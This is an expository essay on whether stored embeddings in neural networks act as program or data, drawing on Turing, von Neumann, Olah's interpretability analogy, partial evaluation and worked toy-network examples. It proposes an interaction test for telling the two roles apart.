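# Program and data in neural networks: how stored embeddings change computation, and what that means for interpreting learned behaviour

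## Parameters, activations and embeddings, and the comparison with a computer program

A neural network is a mathematical function that contains a very large number of adjustable numbers, called *parameters* or *weights*. During training, an optimisation procedure changes them little by little, over many examples, until the function's outputs are close to the desired ones. After training, the parameters stay fixed and are stored in a file. The network combines each input with the parameters layer by layer, computing many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, on the way to an output. Each new input produces new activations.

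Researchers often describe a network's parameters as a program and its inputs and activations as the data the program works on. This description is useful but loose, in large part because of a third kind of object, the *embedding*, which is a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that stands for a word, a phrase, a task or some other item. Networks usually keep embeddings in a table and fetch them as the input requires, and it is not obvious whether a fetched vector is program or data. The answer depends on details of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and on what "program" and "data" mean in an ordinary computer.

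### One token through a transformer

A language model first splits its text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number that identifies one row of the model's *embedding table*. The row is a vector, typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long, and training sets its values along with all the other parameters.

The embedding table can be a large part of a model. Google's *Introducing Gemma 3 270M* describes a small language model with 270 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. Well over half of the parameters, 170 million, are in this lookup table, which stores around 650 numbers per token. The other 100 million make up the rest of the network. The table's share is so high because the vocabulary is large and the rest of the network is small.

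The fetched row becomes the starting value of a running vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the *residual stream*. Each position in the text has its own. A layer multiplies the running vector by a matrix to extract what it needs, computes something, and adds the result back in. After $\ell$ layers the vector at a position is therefore a plain sum,

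$$x_\ell = e + \Delta_1 + \Delta_2 + \dots + \Delta_\ell ,$$

where $e$ is the row from the table and each $\Delta$ is one layer's contribution. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some components do exactly this, and they compare the dimensions of the stream to memory. They also note a trap in the terminology: many people call the running vector itself "the embedding", although after a few layers it can hold information about other tokens as well. In what follows, "embedding" means the stored vector, before any layer has added to it.

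Layers come in pairs, an attention layer and then a feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. An attention layer contains several *heads* that work in parallel, and each head does the following at position $i$:

1. It multiplies the running vector $x_j$ at every available position $j$ by a matrix $W_V$, which gives a "value" vector $v_j$. In models of the GPT type, the available positions are $i$ itself and the ones before it.
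2. It computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for each of those positions. The matrix $W_Q$ turns $x_i$ into a "query", the matrix $W_K$ turns $x_j$ into a "key", and the dot product of query and key gives a score. A function called softmax converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one.
3. It takes the weighted sum $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix $W_O$, and adds the result to the stream at position $i$.

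This amounts to weighted copying. The weights $A_{ij}$ determine where the head copies information from, while $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what it copies and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable. The network computes $A_{ij}$ afresh for every input, so these weights are activations, but they multiply other activations as a parameter would.

The feed-forward block (also called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It consists of two matrices with a nonlinear function $\sigma$ between them:

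$$\Delta = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The first matrix expands the running vector, typically to four times its length. Each number in the expanded vector is the input to one *neuron*. The function $\sigma$ then acts on each number separately, for instance by setting negative values to zero, and the second matrix returns the result to the original length. Without $\sigma$, the two matrices could be replaced by a single matrix.

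After the last layer, an *unembedding* matrix $W_U$ converts the running vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores give the model's prediction of the next token. GPT-3 has 96 layers between the embedding and this final step. Without any layers, a model would reduce to the product $W_U W_E$, where $W_E$ is the embedding table written as a matrix. It would still make predictions, but it would see only the current token, so the best it could do would be to learn how often each token follows another, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

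### Program and data in ordinary computers

The idea that a machine can read a program dates to the mathematics of the 1930s. A Turing machine is an idealised device with a tape divided into squares and a finite list of rules. Each rule covers one combination of the machine's internal state and the symbol under its head, and specifies what to print, which way to move and which state to enter next. The rules are built into the machine, and the tape holds the data.

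In *On Computable Numbers*, Turing (1936) showed that a single machine can do the work of any other if that other machine's rules are written on its tape. For example, the rule "in state 1, on a blank square, print symbol 1, move right and go to state 2" becomes the string DADDCRDAA in Turing's notation, where DA is the first state, D the blank, DC the symbol, R the move and DAA the second state. The universal machine's tape holds a list of such strings, followed by a marker and a running record of the imitated machine's situation. At each step, the universal machine finds the rule that matches the latest situation and uses it to write out the next situation. Turing described the rules as "capable of being taken out and exchanged for others". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out, the program and the record it produces are on the same tape, and the machine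 treats both as letters to copy, mark, erase and compare.

The universal machine's own rules never change. In modern terms it is an *interpreter*, a machine or program that reads another program and carries it out. The strings on the tape are data for the interpreter and also the program of the machine it simulates, so whether they count as program or data depends on which machine is being described.

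Designers of practical computers took up a version of this a decade later. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument* (1946), Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann contrasted special-purpose machines, whose instructions are part of their physical design, with an all-purpose machine, which has to store its instructions somewhere. In a stored-program design, engineers code the instructions ("orders") as numbers so that one memory can hold both instructions and data, provided the machine can "in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

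Burks and colleagues show why this matters with the example of interpolation, which estimates a value from nearby entries in a table. The location of those entries in memory depends on the number being looked up, which the machine has probably only just computed. They therefore wanted an instruction that could insert a computed result into the address part of another instruction, so that data could change what the second instruction does.

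The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says there are good reasons to think that von Neumann knew Turing's main results, but this does not show that von Neumann's memory came directly from Turing's tape. The encyclopedia also rejects the story that Turing invented the modern computer, which grew out of many people's work.

### Olah's comparison

*Mechanistic interpretability* is the field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their behaviour. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a demanding standard for success: someone understands a network's decision-making if they can use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach another practical goal such as controlling it. Much of the field proceeds by reverse engineering, and this is where the comparison with programs does its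 work. Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021), in *Visualizing Weights*, had already likened weights to compiled assembly instructions and neurons to a processor's registers or a program's variables. The following year Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, laid out the whole set of parallels:

| Ordinary computer program | Neural network |
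|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Architecture |
| Program state or memory | Activations (a layer's representation) |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A program binary is the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces, without the names and comments that made the original code readable. The architecture is the arrangement of operations (lookup, attention, feed-forward block) before the parameters are set. The same architecture computes a different function when given different parameters, much as a processor does when given a different binary. A feature direction is a combination of neurons that tracks some property of the input. Olah admits that "feature" is hard to define well, but leans towards defining features as the independent units that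 a network's representation can be decomposed into.

For Olah, the comparison suggests a way to understand a network despite its enormous input space, which grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With Gemma's vocabulary there are about $10^{54}$ different texts of just ten tokens, far too many to test. Researchers can study toy networks with few inputs, or only the neighbourhood of a single input. Olah was once attracted to the view that only realistic inputs matter, but he argues that these still vary in a great many ways, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. Programmers who reverse engineer an unfamiliar binary face an equally intractable input space, and they often succeed because the code, like a network's parameters, is a finite description of behaviour that doesn't list every case.

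This finite description helps mainly because there are far fewer parameters than cases they cover. A complete list of those $10^{54}$ texts with the model's answer to each would also be finite. But even with a short, complete description of a machine, we may be unable to work out what the machine will do. In the same 1936 paper, Turing proved that no machine can take the description of an arbitrary machine and determine whether it will ever print a given symbol. The theorem does not apply directly to one pass through a transformer, which always finishes after a fixed number of steps, but it is a reason to doubt that having the program is the same as understanding it. Olah expects reverse engineering a neural network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

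He also ties the meaning of a parameter to the activations on either side of it. A reader can't interpret `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y are, and the same is true of a weight of 0.7 between two neurons. In his words, "Each parameter describes how previous activations affect later activations." Voss and colleagues give the example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that detects cars because its input weights make it respond to windows above wheels. A reader can see this in the raw weights only after working out what the input neurons respond to. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) gave the name *circuit* to a set of features and the weighted connections between them.

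Researchers therefore have to find the right variables before they can read the program, and Olah suggests that this search is arguably the central task. If it succeeded perfectly, they could read each parameter separately as a link between two features they understood. In practice, many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the network's own units are not reliably the right variables. Sharkey and colleagues say the same of attention heads. They divide reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing those proposals, and in 2025 they found shortcomings in every stage. Some newer methods try to break up the weights instead of the activations, and these are relevant to what an interpretation of learned behaviour should contain.

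### Where an embedding table fits badly

Olah's table has no separate line for embeddings. An embedding table consists of parameters, so it should count as part of the program binary. Training produced it, it is stored in the same file as the other weights, and it does not change from one input to the next.

However, the network uses the embedding table like data. A token selects one row, and the other quarter of a million rows are not used at that position, whereas a feed-forward matrix multiplies every vector that passes through its layer. Burks and colleagues listed "tables of functions", such as the equation of state of a fluid, among the digital information a machine must hold for a calculation, and listed the instructions separately. By that classification, a table that a machine reads during a run is data, however long it has been stored.

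The row then enters the residual stream. Unless the model rescales it or adds position information, the first layer receives the same numbers that are stored in the file. These numbers count as parameters under one line of Olah's table and as activations under another.

The comparison has a reasonable defence. Looking up a row is the same arithmetic as multiplying a matrix by a vector with a one in the chosen token's place and zeros elsewhere, which is why the embedding table can appear as the matrix $W_E$ in the formula for the model without layers. Every entry in the table is then an ordinary weight that connects the presence of a particular token to one dimension of the stream, as Olah says a parameter should. Real binaries also contain constants and tables along with their instructions, so the comparison doesn't require every parameter to be an instruction.

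All of that is correct, but if the same operation can be written as either a lookup or a multiplication, its form cannot settle whether the table is program or data. Calling all embedding tables data doesn't work either. In the model without layers, everything learned in training is in the two tables, so if both were data, there would be no learned program. In a full transformer, the fetched row feeds the queries and keys as well as the values, so it can affect which other positions a head copies from. That looks more like the computed address in the interpolation example than like an entry in a table of fluid properties.

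The 1946 computer design needed some way to distinguish a number from an order, but a transformer has no label that marks a vector as an instruction. All its vectors travel in one stream through the same matrices. To tell whether a stored value works as program or as data, we therefore have to examine how changing it affects the rest of the computation, which requires an exact test.

A researcher trying to interpret a network might study its *core*, the shared weights that process whichever embedding rows the input selects, and treat the embedding table as a list of word meanings. In some networks, this would recover the whole algorithm. Turing's universal machine is the opposite extreme because its built-in rules are the same whichever machine it imitates. A researcher who understood those rules perfectly would still know nothing about the calculation in progress. Where does a trained network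 lie between these extremes, and how much of what it has learned to do could be stored in its embedding table, where someone who studied only the core would miss it?

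## When a stored value counts as program and when as data

To state the test exactly, let $F(p, x)$ be the output of a network, where $p$ is one stored value and $x$ is all the remaining input. In a language model, $p$ might be a row of the embedding table and $x$ the rest of the text. The core weights are part of $F$.

### Holding one input fixed

If $p$ is fixed, the output depends only on $x$, which gives a function $F_p(x) = F(p, x)$. A different value of $p$ may give a different function. Mathematicians call this step *currying*. It works for every function of two inputs, so it is no evidence that $p$ is a program.

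Programmers use the same step to make software faster. *Partial evaluation* takes a program and part of its input, does in advance all the computation that depends only on that part, and produces a new program that needs only the rest of the input. Williams and Perugini (2016), in *Revisiting the Futamura Projections*, illustrate it with a program that raises a base to an exponent. With the exponent fixed at 2, partial evaluation turns it into a squaring program, which takes 3 and returns 9. The 2 is now part of the code instead of a separate input.

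An interpreter also has two inputs, a source program and the data that program runs on. Specialising the interpreter to one source program amounts to compiling that program. *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) states this as an equation. If *univ* is a universal program, specialising it to a program *source* gives a new program *target* such that *target*(*d*) = *source*(*d*) for every input *d*. Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 that such specialised programs always exist, and partial evaluation is an efficient way to produce them.

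A power program takes an exponent as input in exactly the same way that an interpreter takes a source program, yet few people would call the number 2 a program. The distinction depends on which machine reads the input, as it does for the strings on the tape of Turing's universal machine. The exponent only sets how many times the power program multiplies a base by itself, whereas a source program can make the interpreter do anything its language can express.

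So it makes sense to treat "program" and "data" as roles that a value has for a particular reader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* reports a similar argument about hardware and software. James Moor argued in 1978 that the division between them is useful in practice but does not separate two kinds of thing.

### Four logical functions from one stored number

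A very small network shows how a stored number can take on a program role. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each 0 or 1, and $s = x_1 + x_2$. The function ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The network computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(s - e) - \text{ReLU}(s - e - 1),$$

where $e$ is the stored number. As $s$ rises, $y$ stays at 0 until $s$ reaches $e$, climbs to 1 over the next unit, and then stays at 1. The weights never change, but $e$ decides where the climb happens:

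| $e$ | $y$ at $s=0$ | $y$ at $s=1$ | $y$ at $s=2$ | Function | Network after partial evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | TRUE | $1$ |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | OR | $s - \text{ReLU}(s-1)$ |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | AND | $\text{ReLU}(s-1)$ |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | FALSE | $0$ |

The last column comes from substituting each value of $e$ and simplifying, given that $s$ is always between 0 and 2. The four results look like four different networks. Someone who had the original weights but not $e$ would know that the network computes some kind of threshold, but not whether it computes OR or AND.

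No value of $e$ gives XOR ("one or the other but not both"), which needs the outputs 0, 1, 0, because $y$ never falls as $s$ rises. Fractional values don't give XOR either. For example, $e = 0.5$ gives 0, 0.5, 1, the average of the two inputs. Of the eight ways to assign 0 or 1 to the three values of $s$, only the four in the table never fall as $s$ rises. The weights therefore determine which functions are available, and $e$ selects one of them.

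A second stored number lets the network compute more functions. The network can compute the same rising function twice, once with $e_1$ and once with $e_2$, and subtract the second result from the first. With $e_1 = 0$ and $e_2 = 1$, this gives OR minus AND, which is XOR. Such pairs reach seven of the eight functions. The exception is XNOR ("both or neither"), whose output has to fall and then rise again as more inputs turn on.

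In this network $e$ acts as a *bias*, a constant added to a unit's input before the nonlinear function. Changing biases alone can give a very long menu of functions. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks with one hidden layer in which they froze all the other weights at random values and trained only the biases. They proved that for any continuous function on a bounded region of inputs, and any desired accuracy, a wide enough layer will with high probability have some setting of the biases that approximates the function that closely. The proof relies on a huge random layer containing, by chance, units close to the ones the target function needs, while strongly negative biases switch off the others. The required widths are enormous, and the theorem shows only that such biases exist, so it has little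 bearing on how large a practical network should be.

The experiments used a network of more ordinary size, with one frozen layer of 32,000 units. It handled seven image-classification tasks, including handwritten digits, clothing and characters from several scripts, with a separately trained bias vector for each task. Its accuracy was close to that of a fully trained network of the same size on most of the tasks, and significantly worse on only one. Each bias vector had about 32,000 numbers, while the fully trained network had about 25 million trainable parameters.

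This is strong evidence that a stored vector can select a learned function while the weights stay fixed. The result doesn't transfer directly to an embedding table. A bias vector has one free number for every unit, but an embedding reaches the units through a matrix and usually has far fewer numbers than the layer has units, so it cannot set each unit's threshold independently.

### The interaction test

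Compare the OR/AND network with this one:

$$y = w\,(x + e) = wx + we .$$

Here too $e$ is a stored number that the network adds to its input, but replacing $e$ with $e'$ changes the output by $w(e' - e)$ for every $x$. In the OR/AND network, a ReLU follows the subtraction, so the effect of $e$ depends on $s$. Whether a stored value counts as program or data therefore depends on the operations that follow it as well as on how it enters the network.

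The comparison suggests a test: $p$ has a program role if, for some alternative value $p'$, the difference

$$F(p, x) - F(p', x)$$

varies with $x$. If the difference is the same for every $x$, whichever alternative one tries, $p$ has a data role. OR minus AND is 0, 1, 0 as $s$ goes from 0 to 2, so $e$ passes. The words "for some alternative" are necessary. TRUE minus FALSE is 1 for every input, and an experimenter who tried only $e = -1$ and $e = 2$ would wrongly conclude that $e$ was data.

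A value fails the test for every pair of settings exactly when the network has the form $F(p,x) = g(p) + h(x)$, the sum of a part that depends only on $p$ and a part that depends only on $x$. Statisticians call any departure from this form an *interaction*, hence the name.

Unfortunately, the test treats $p$ and $x$ symmetrically. To say that the difference varies with $x$ is to say that, for some pair of values of each,

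$$F(p, x) - F(p', x) - F(p, x') + F(p', x') \neq 0 .$$

The expression stays the same if $p$ and $x$ swap places. So whenever $p$ has a program role with respect to $x$ under the test, $x$ also has one with respect to $p$. In the OR/AND network, one could just as well say that the two binary inputs determine what the network does with $e$.

In *Gated networks*, Sigaud, Masson and colleagues (2015) survey networks that multiply the outputs of neurons together. In the basic design, output $j$ is a weighted sum of the products $x_i h_k$ of two input layers. If $h$ is fixed, it in effect supplies a matrix that acts on $x$, and the reverse is true if $x$ is fixed. They call the architecture "completely symmetric", and nothing in the equations marks one layer as the controller.

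Whether a stored value counts as program or data can also depend on which output the experimenter measures. Suppose a stored vector adds 1 to a language model's score for some token, whatever the text. The vector has a data role if the experimenter measures scores. But the model then converts scores to probabilities, and the same addition raises a probability of 50% to about 73% and a probability of 1% to less than 3%. The effect on probabilities therefore varies with the text, so the vector has a program role by that measure. Neither choice is wrong, but a result means little unless the experimenter reports which output they measured.

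Two further marks help distinguish program from data despite the symmetry between $p$ and $x$. One is *reuse*, meaning that $p$ stays the same while $x$ takes many different values. Williams and Perugini describe interpretation this way, with a program that may run many times and an input that may vary between runs. When two values interact, the one that stays fixed is the better candidate for the program.

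The other mark is *range*, the number of different functions of $x$ that the possible values of $p$ can select. Range depends on how $p$ is connected to the network as well as on the size of $p$. For example, *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) proves that a network that uses a context embedding to generate weights, which then multiply other signals, can compute exactly some functions that a ReLU network with the embedding as an extra input can only approximate.

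The interaction test, supplemented by reuse and range, is a working definition, as there seems to be no established one to adopt. Even for the narrower question of how to separate instructions from data in a prompt, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) found no accepted definition and had to propose its own. Biologists have had a similar dispute about whether DNA is a program. *The cellular computer DNA* applied sophistication, a measure meant to capture meaningful complexity, to that question and offered "DNA as data" as an alternative metaphor.

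The marks can also conflict. A post on the blog Freedom to Tinker describes code that its author wrote only to prove theorems in logic, which requires only that a valid program of a certain type exists. Nobody ever ran the code. It counts as a program if judged by its capability, but not if judged by its author's intention. Under the working definition, it could have a wide range but no reuse, which seems a fair description and better than forcing a yes or no.

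### Five cases

| Stored value $p$ | Remaining input $x$ | Does the effect of changing $p$ depend on $x$? | Reuse | What $p$ can select |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A multiplier | The number to multiply | Yes | Depends on the use | Straight lines through zero |
| A phone-book entry | The area code to put in front | No | Every call to that person | Shifted copies of one function |
| A configuration file | The user's document | Usually | A whole run of the software | A preset list of behaviours |
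| A lookup table of answers | The question | Yes | Every question | Any function of the question |
| A sentence of instructions | The text to work on | Yes, if the model follows it | One text or many | An open-ended set of tasks |

Multiplication shows why reuse matters. When a rectangle's length is multiplied by its width to get its area, neither number is more like a program than the other. A tax rate that a shop applies to every price can reasonably be called a program, though only in a weak sense, because it can only scale the price.

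In the phone book example, the stored entry is a seven-digit local number $p$ and the input is an area code $x$. The full number is $10{,}000{,}000\,x + p$, so changing $p$ shifts the result by the same amount in every area, and $p$ counts as data. If $x$ also includes the name being looked up, replacing Ada's number affects only searches for Ada. The difference then varies with $x$, so the entry counts as program, but only because $x$ selects which entry is read. The same thing would happen with an embedding table, because a row affects only texts that contain its token. To get a useful answer, an experimenter has to keep the choice of row fixed and vary the rest of the text.

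Configuration files fall between program and data. Abreu (2023), in *Concepts and Paradigms for Neuromorphic Programming*, discusses them for computers modelled on the brain, where hardware and software are hard to separate. A configuration can count as part of the hardware, so that changing it gives a different machine, or as part of the software, so that changing it runs a different program on the same machine. Abreu leaves the choice to the programmer. He distinguishes configuring, which selects from a set that the designers built in, from programming, where the possibilities are typically infinite because programs can be combined into larger ones. Ten on/off settings, for example, allow 1,024 combinations, all built in by the designers. On this view, the number $e$ in the OR/AND network is a configuration file with a single setting.

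The lookup table is the awkward case. With two binary inputs it needs four entries, and the sixteen ways to fill them give all sixteen logical functions, XOR and XNOR included. By all three marks it is as much a program as anything could be, although it looks like the plainest sort of data. Range even breaks the symmetry here. With $n$ binary inputs, the table selects among $2^{2^n}$ functions of the input, while the input can only select which of $2^n$ entries to read. (In the OR/AND network the corresponding numbers are four and three, so there range hardly helps and reuse has to do the work.)

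Even someone who accepts this verdict may feel that something is missing. The three marks concern control over a function, and a table of answers can completely determine which function the machine computes without containing a method for computing it. Each entry in the table supplies only one answer and is as data-like as a phone number. Whether something counts as program or data can therefore depend on how much of the stored value is examined. Whether stored facts can be separated from stored procedures is a further question.

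Whether an instruction acts as program or data depends on how the model interprets it. "Translate this into French" changes what the model does with every word that follows when it comes before a document. If the same sentence appears inside a document the model is already translating, it should only add one more French sentence to the output. In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) describe this intended division in almost the same terms as the $F(p,x)$ notation, with instructions determining the function and data becoming its input. A conventional model looks up the same vector for "translate" in both places, so, as they point out, it has to work out the role from context.

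### The argument for blurring

With the test in hand, the case for saying that neural networks blur program and data becomes short enough to check one premise at a time:

1. Some stored vectors have a program role.
2. The network stores and fetches these vectors in the same way as data.
3. Therefore, sorting the parts of a network by where they are stored does not sort them by role.

The OR/AND network and the seven-task experiment both support the first premise. Neither involves the embedding table of a trained language model, so how often the premise holds there still has to be tested. Table entries that multiply other signals are the most direct place to look.

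The second premise requires only that fetching a program look like fetching data. Suppose a table has four rows that hold −1, 0, 1 and 2. The input selects a row, and the network fetches the number and computes $y$. The fetch would work the same way if the rows held phone numbers. The fetched value could still be a program, since ordinary computers fetch programs all the time, but that is consistent with the premise.

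The conclusion still doesn't follow. If all the table's rows shared one role and all the core weights shared one role, whether or not the two roles were the same, we could still tell a value's role from where it is stored. The argument also needs the premise that values with different roles are stored in the same place. Suppose each row holds two numbers, $e$ and $c$, and the network outputs $y + c$. The network fetches both numbers in one operation, but $e$ chooses the logical function and $c$ shifts the answer. Core weights can have different roles too, since a bias that the network adds at the very end shifts the output by a constant and therefore has a data role.

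Ordinary files behave like this too. Princeton CITP's *Programs vs. Data* gives the example of a Word document, which is mostly data but may contain small programs called macros. Nobody can tell whether it does by double-clicking it. A document in PostScript, a format for describing printed pages, looks like a passive page but is itself a program for drawing one.

A critic can resist the first premise by insisting that the program is $F$ and everything else is its input. The OR/AND network is then a single program with three inputs, one of which is $e$. This is consistent, and it is how a programmer would normally describe the power function. But $F$ alone does not determine whether the network computes OR or AND, so identifying the program no longer explains what the network does, which was the reason for identifying it. A researcher who wants that explanation must study some of the data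 as well.

With the extra premise, the argument is sound for the toy network. It shows that we can't classify values as program or data based on storage. It doesn't show that there is no difference between the two, because its first premise relies on that difference.

### Does everything become a program?

One objection is that the test counts far too many things as programs. Deep networks contain many nonlinear functions, so almost any two inputs will interact somewhere. The word "not" changes the effect of the words around it, but so does nearly every other word, at least a little. Because the test is symmetric, the rest of the text also acts as a program for each word. If everything is a program, calling an embedding a program doesn't distinguish it from any other input.

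Part of the answer is that some things do fail: the $e$ in $w(x+e)$, the local phone number, the bias at the very end. But in a deep network exact failures will be rare, and there the complaint is right about the yes-or-no version of the test. A better answer is to measure how much of the effect varies. Let $D(x) = F(p,x) - F(p',x)$ be the effect of swapping one stored value for another. One simple measure is

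$$r = \frac{\text{variance of } D(x)}{\text{average of } D(x)^2},$$

taken over the inputs of interest, for any swap that has some effect. It is 0 when the swap shifts every output equally and 1 when the shifts cancel out on average, so that the whole effect lies in how the output depends on $x$.

If the four inputs to the OR/AND network are equally likely, changing AND to OR gives $D = 0, 1, 1, 0$. The averages of $D$ and its square are both one half, and the variance is one quarter, so $r = 0.5$. In $w(x+e)$, $r$ is 0. Changing a lookup table from XOR to XNOR flips every answer, which raises two outputs by 1 and lowers two by 1, so $r = 1$. The measure puts these examples in a sensible order according to how much the stored value acts as a program.

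The measure $r$ is far from perfect because it depends on the set of inputs as well as the stored value $e$. If exactly one of the two inputs is always 1, changing $e$ from AND to OR always adds 1 to the output, so $r$ drops to 0 and $e$ appears to be data. $r$ also leaves out the size of the effect, which an experimenter would have to report separately, along with reuse and range.

A similar graded measurement already exists for instructions in prompts. Zverev and colleagues (2024) placed the same short request, called a probe, either among a model's instructions or in the text the model was supposed to process. One probe asks what a group of crows is called. If the main task is to judge the mood of a passage about a product launch, the word "murder" in the output shows that the model answered the probe, because the word would hardly appear otherwise. The score considers only the probes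 that a model answers when they are among the instructions, and measures the share of these that it leaves unanswered when they are in the text. A model that joined the two parts into one would score zero. They built 9,160 items, and every model they tested fell well short of cleanly separating instructions from text.

Changing the embeddings can also raise the score. In *ASIDE*, Zverev and colleagues rotated the embedding of every token in the data part by a fixed quarter turn, so that the vector indicated which part the token came from, and then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instruction-following examples. These models scored 12 to 44 percentage points higher than models with conventional embeddings and the same fine-tuning. The score measures something narrower than $r$, namely whether a model treats the same words differently in two places. Still, if the distinction between program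 and data were empty, changing the embeddings would not affect the score.

In the graded version, no value of $r$ marks a natural cut-off between data and program, and the values change with the choice of output or inputs. Comparisons within one network are more reliable. If swapping one row of a table changes how the output depends on the rest of the text, while swapping another row mostly shifts the output by a constant, the two rows have different roles, even though the network stores them side by side.

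## How an embedding-table entry changes later computation

A row in an embedding table is a list of numbers, so it can act as a program only through the operations the model applies to it after the lookup. In a transformer, a row can push neurons across their thresholds, change which positions an attention head copies from, or multiply other signals directly. Rows in an ordinary embedding table act mainly through thresholds and attention, because the model only puts them into the residual stream. Some recent models have additional tables whose rows multiply other signals, and the clearest experiments have been done on these tables.

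### Pushing neurons across their thresholds

By the time a token reaches a feed-forward block, its running vector is $x = e + h$, where $e$ is the token's row and $h$ is everything the layers have added since. A neuron with input weights $w$ and bias $b$ therefore receives

$$w \cdot x + b = w \cdot h + (b + w \cdot e).$$

The row changes the neuron's effective bias from $b$ to $b + w \cdot e$. If $\sigma$ is ReLU, the neuron outputs zero until $w \cdot h$ exceeds $-(b + w \cdot e)$, so a different row changes that threshold. The stored number in the OR/AND network worked the same way.

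Moving thresholds can even reverse the direction of a response. Suppose the running vector contains one number $c$ from the context and two numbers $a_1$ and $a_2$ from the row, and the block computes

$$y = \text{ReLU}(c + a_1) + \text{ReLU}(-c + a_2).$$

With the row $(10, -10)$, the right-hand neuron outputs zero for every $c$ between −10 and 10, so $y = 10 + c$. With the row $(-10, 10)$, the left-hand neuron outputs zero over the same range, so $y = 10 - c$. The weights are the same in both cases, but the output rises with $c$ for one row and falls for the other. Swapping the rows changes the output by $2c$. If $c$ averages zero, the measure $r$ from the previous section is 1, its most program-like value.

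A row in a real model is more limited than this, since it can't set each neuron's threshold separately. *JTok* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the layer equations that most current language models use, in which each attention layer and feed-forward block first rescales the running vector to a standard size. Adding a large row therefore shrinks everything else in the vector. If the context contributes $(0, 4)$ and the row is $(3, 0)$, the row increases the vector's length from 4 to 5. After rescaling to length 1, the second number is 0.8, where it would have been 1 without the row, even though the row has a zero in that place. Rescaling alone makes almost every row interact with its context a little.

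### Redirecting attention

If we ignore the rescaling and write $x_i = e + h$ again, the score that an attention head at position $i$ gives to the key $k_j$ at position $j$ splits into two parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = (W_Q h) \cdot k_j + (W_Q e) \cdot k_j .$$

The part of the score that contains $e$ is the row's contribution, and it can differ for each position $j$. Adding the same amount to every score, such as 5, leaves the softmax attention weights unchanged. A row can therefore affect the weights through the query only by raising some positions' scores relative to others, and which positions those are depends on how the rest of the text has affected their keys.

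An attention head might read from two earlier positions with keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ and values 10 and 20. The query $(2, 0)$ gives scores of 2 and 0, which softmax converts to weights of about 0.88 and 0.12, so the head outputs about 11.2. The query $(0, 2)$ reverses the weights, and the head outputs about 18.8. An embedding-table row that changes the first query into the second therefore makes the head read mostly from the second position instead of the first.

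The row also feeds the key at its own position, which affects whether later positions copy from there. Its effect on the value vector is more like that of data, because with the attention weights held fixed, a different value shifts the head's output by a fixed amount. The thresholds and the query act at the token's own position, so the row can affect other positions only through its key and value, when some head copies from it.

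### Multiplying by a row

Addition needs a threshold, a softmax or some other nonlinear step before it can change how the network responds to its other inputs. Multiplication needs nothing further. Many current language models already multiply signals in their feed-forward blocks, which have three matrices instead of two:

$$y = W_d\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot (W_u x)\big).$$

Here $W_u$ (the *up-projection*) and $W_g$ (the *gate projection*) each expand the running vector into a longer list, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero, so each gate output lets a signal through, weakens it or blocks it. The *down-projection* $W_d$ returns the result to the original length.

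Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced the up-projection with a table lookup:

$$y = W_d\big(\text{SiLU}(W_g x) \odot U[t]\big),$$

where $t$ is the number of the current token and $U[t]$ is its row. Each altered layer has its own table, separate from the ordinary embedding table at the start of the model. They wanted to store more in a model without more computation per token, and a lookup is much cheaper than a matrix multiplication. Their largest model stores 6.75 billion parameters but uses only 1.41 billion of them on any one token.

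The order of multiplication makes no difference, so the same equation can be written as

$$y = W_d\,\text{diag}(U[t])\,\text{SiLU}(W_g x),$$

where $\text{diag}(U[t])$ is a matrix with the row's numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying $W_d$ by it rescales the columns of $W_d$, one column for each number in the row. In effect, every token comes with its own version of the down-projection.

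Suppose a block has $W_d = (1, -1)$ and the context produces gate outputs of 3 and 2. The embedding-table row $(1, 1)$ leaves the weights unchanged, so the block subtracts the second output from the first and gets $3 - 2 = 1$. The row $(1, -1)$ changes the weights to $(1, 1)$, so the block adds the outputs and gets $3 + 2 = 5$.

For any gate outputs $g_1$ and $g_2$, swapping these two rows changes the output by $2g_2$. The row passes the interaction test as long as $g_2$ varies with the context. If $g_2$ were 2 in every text, the swap would always add 4 and the row would have a data role, even though it still multiplies. So multiplication alone doesn't guarantee a program role.

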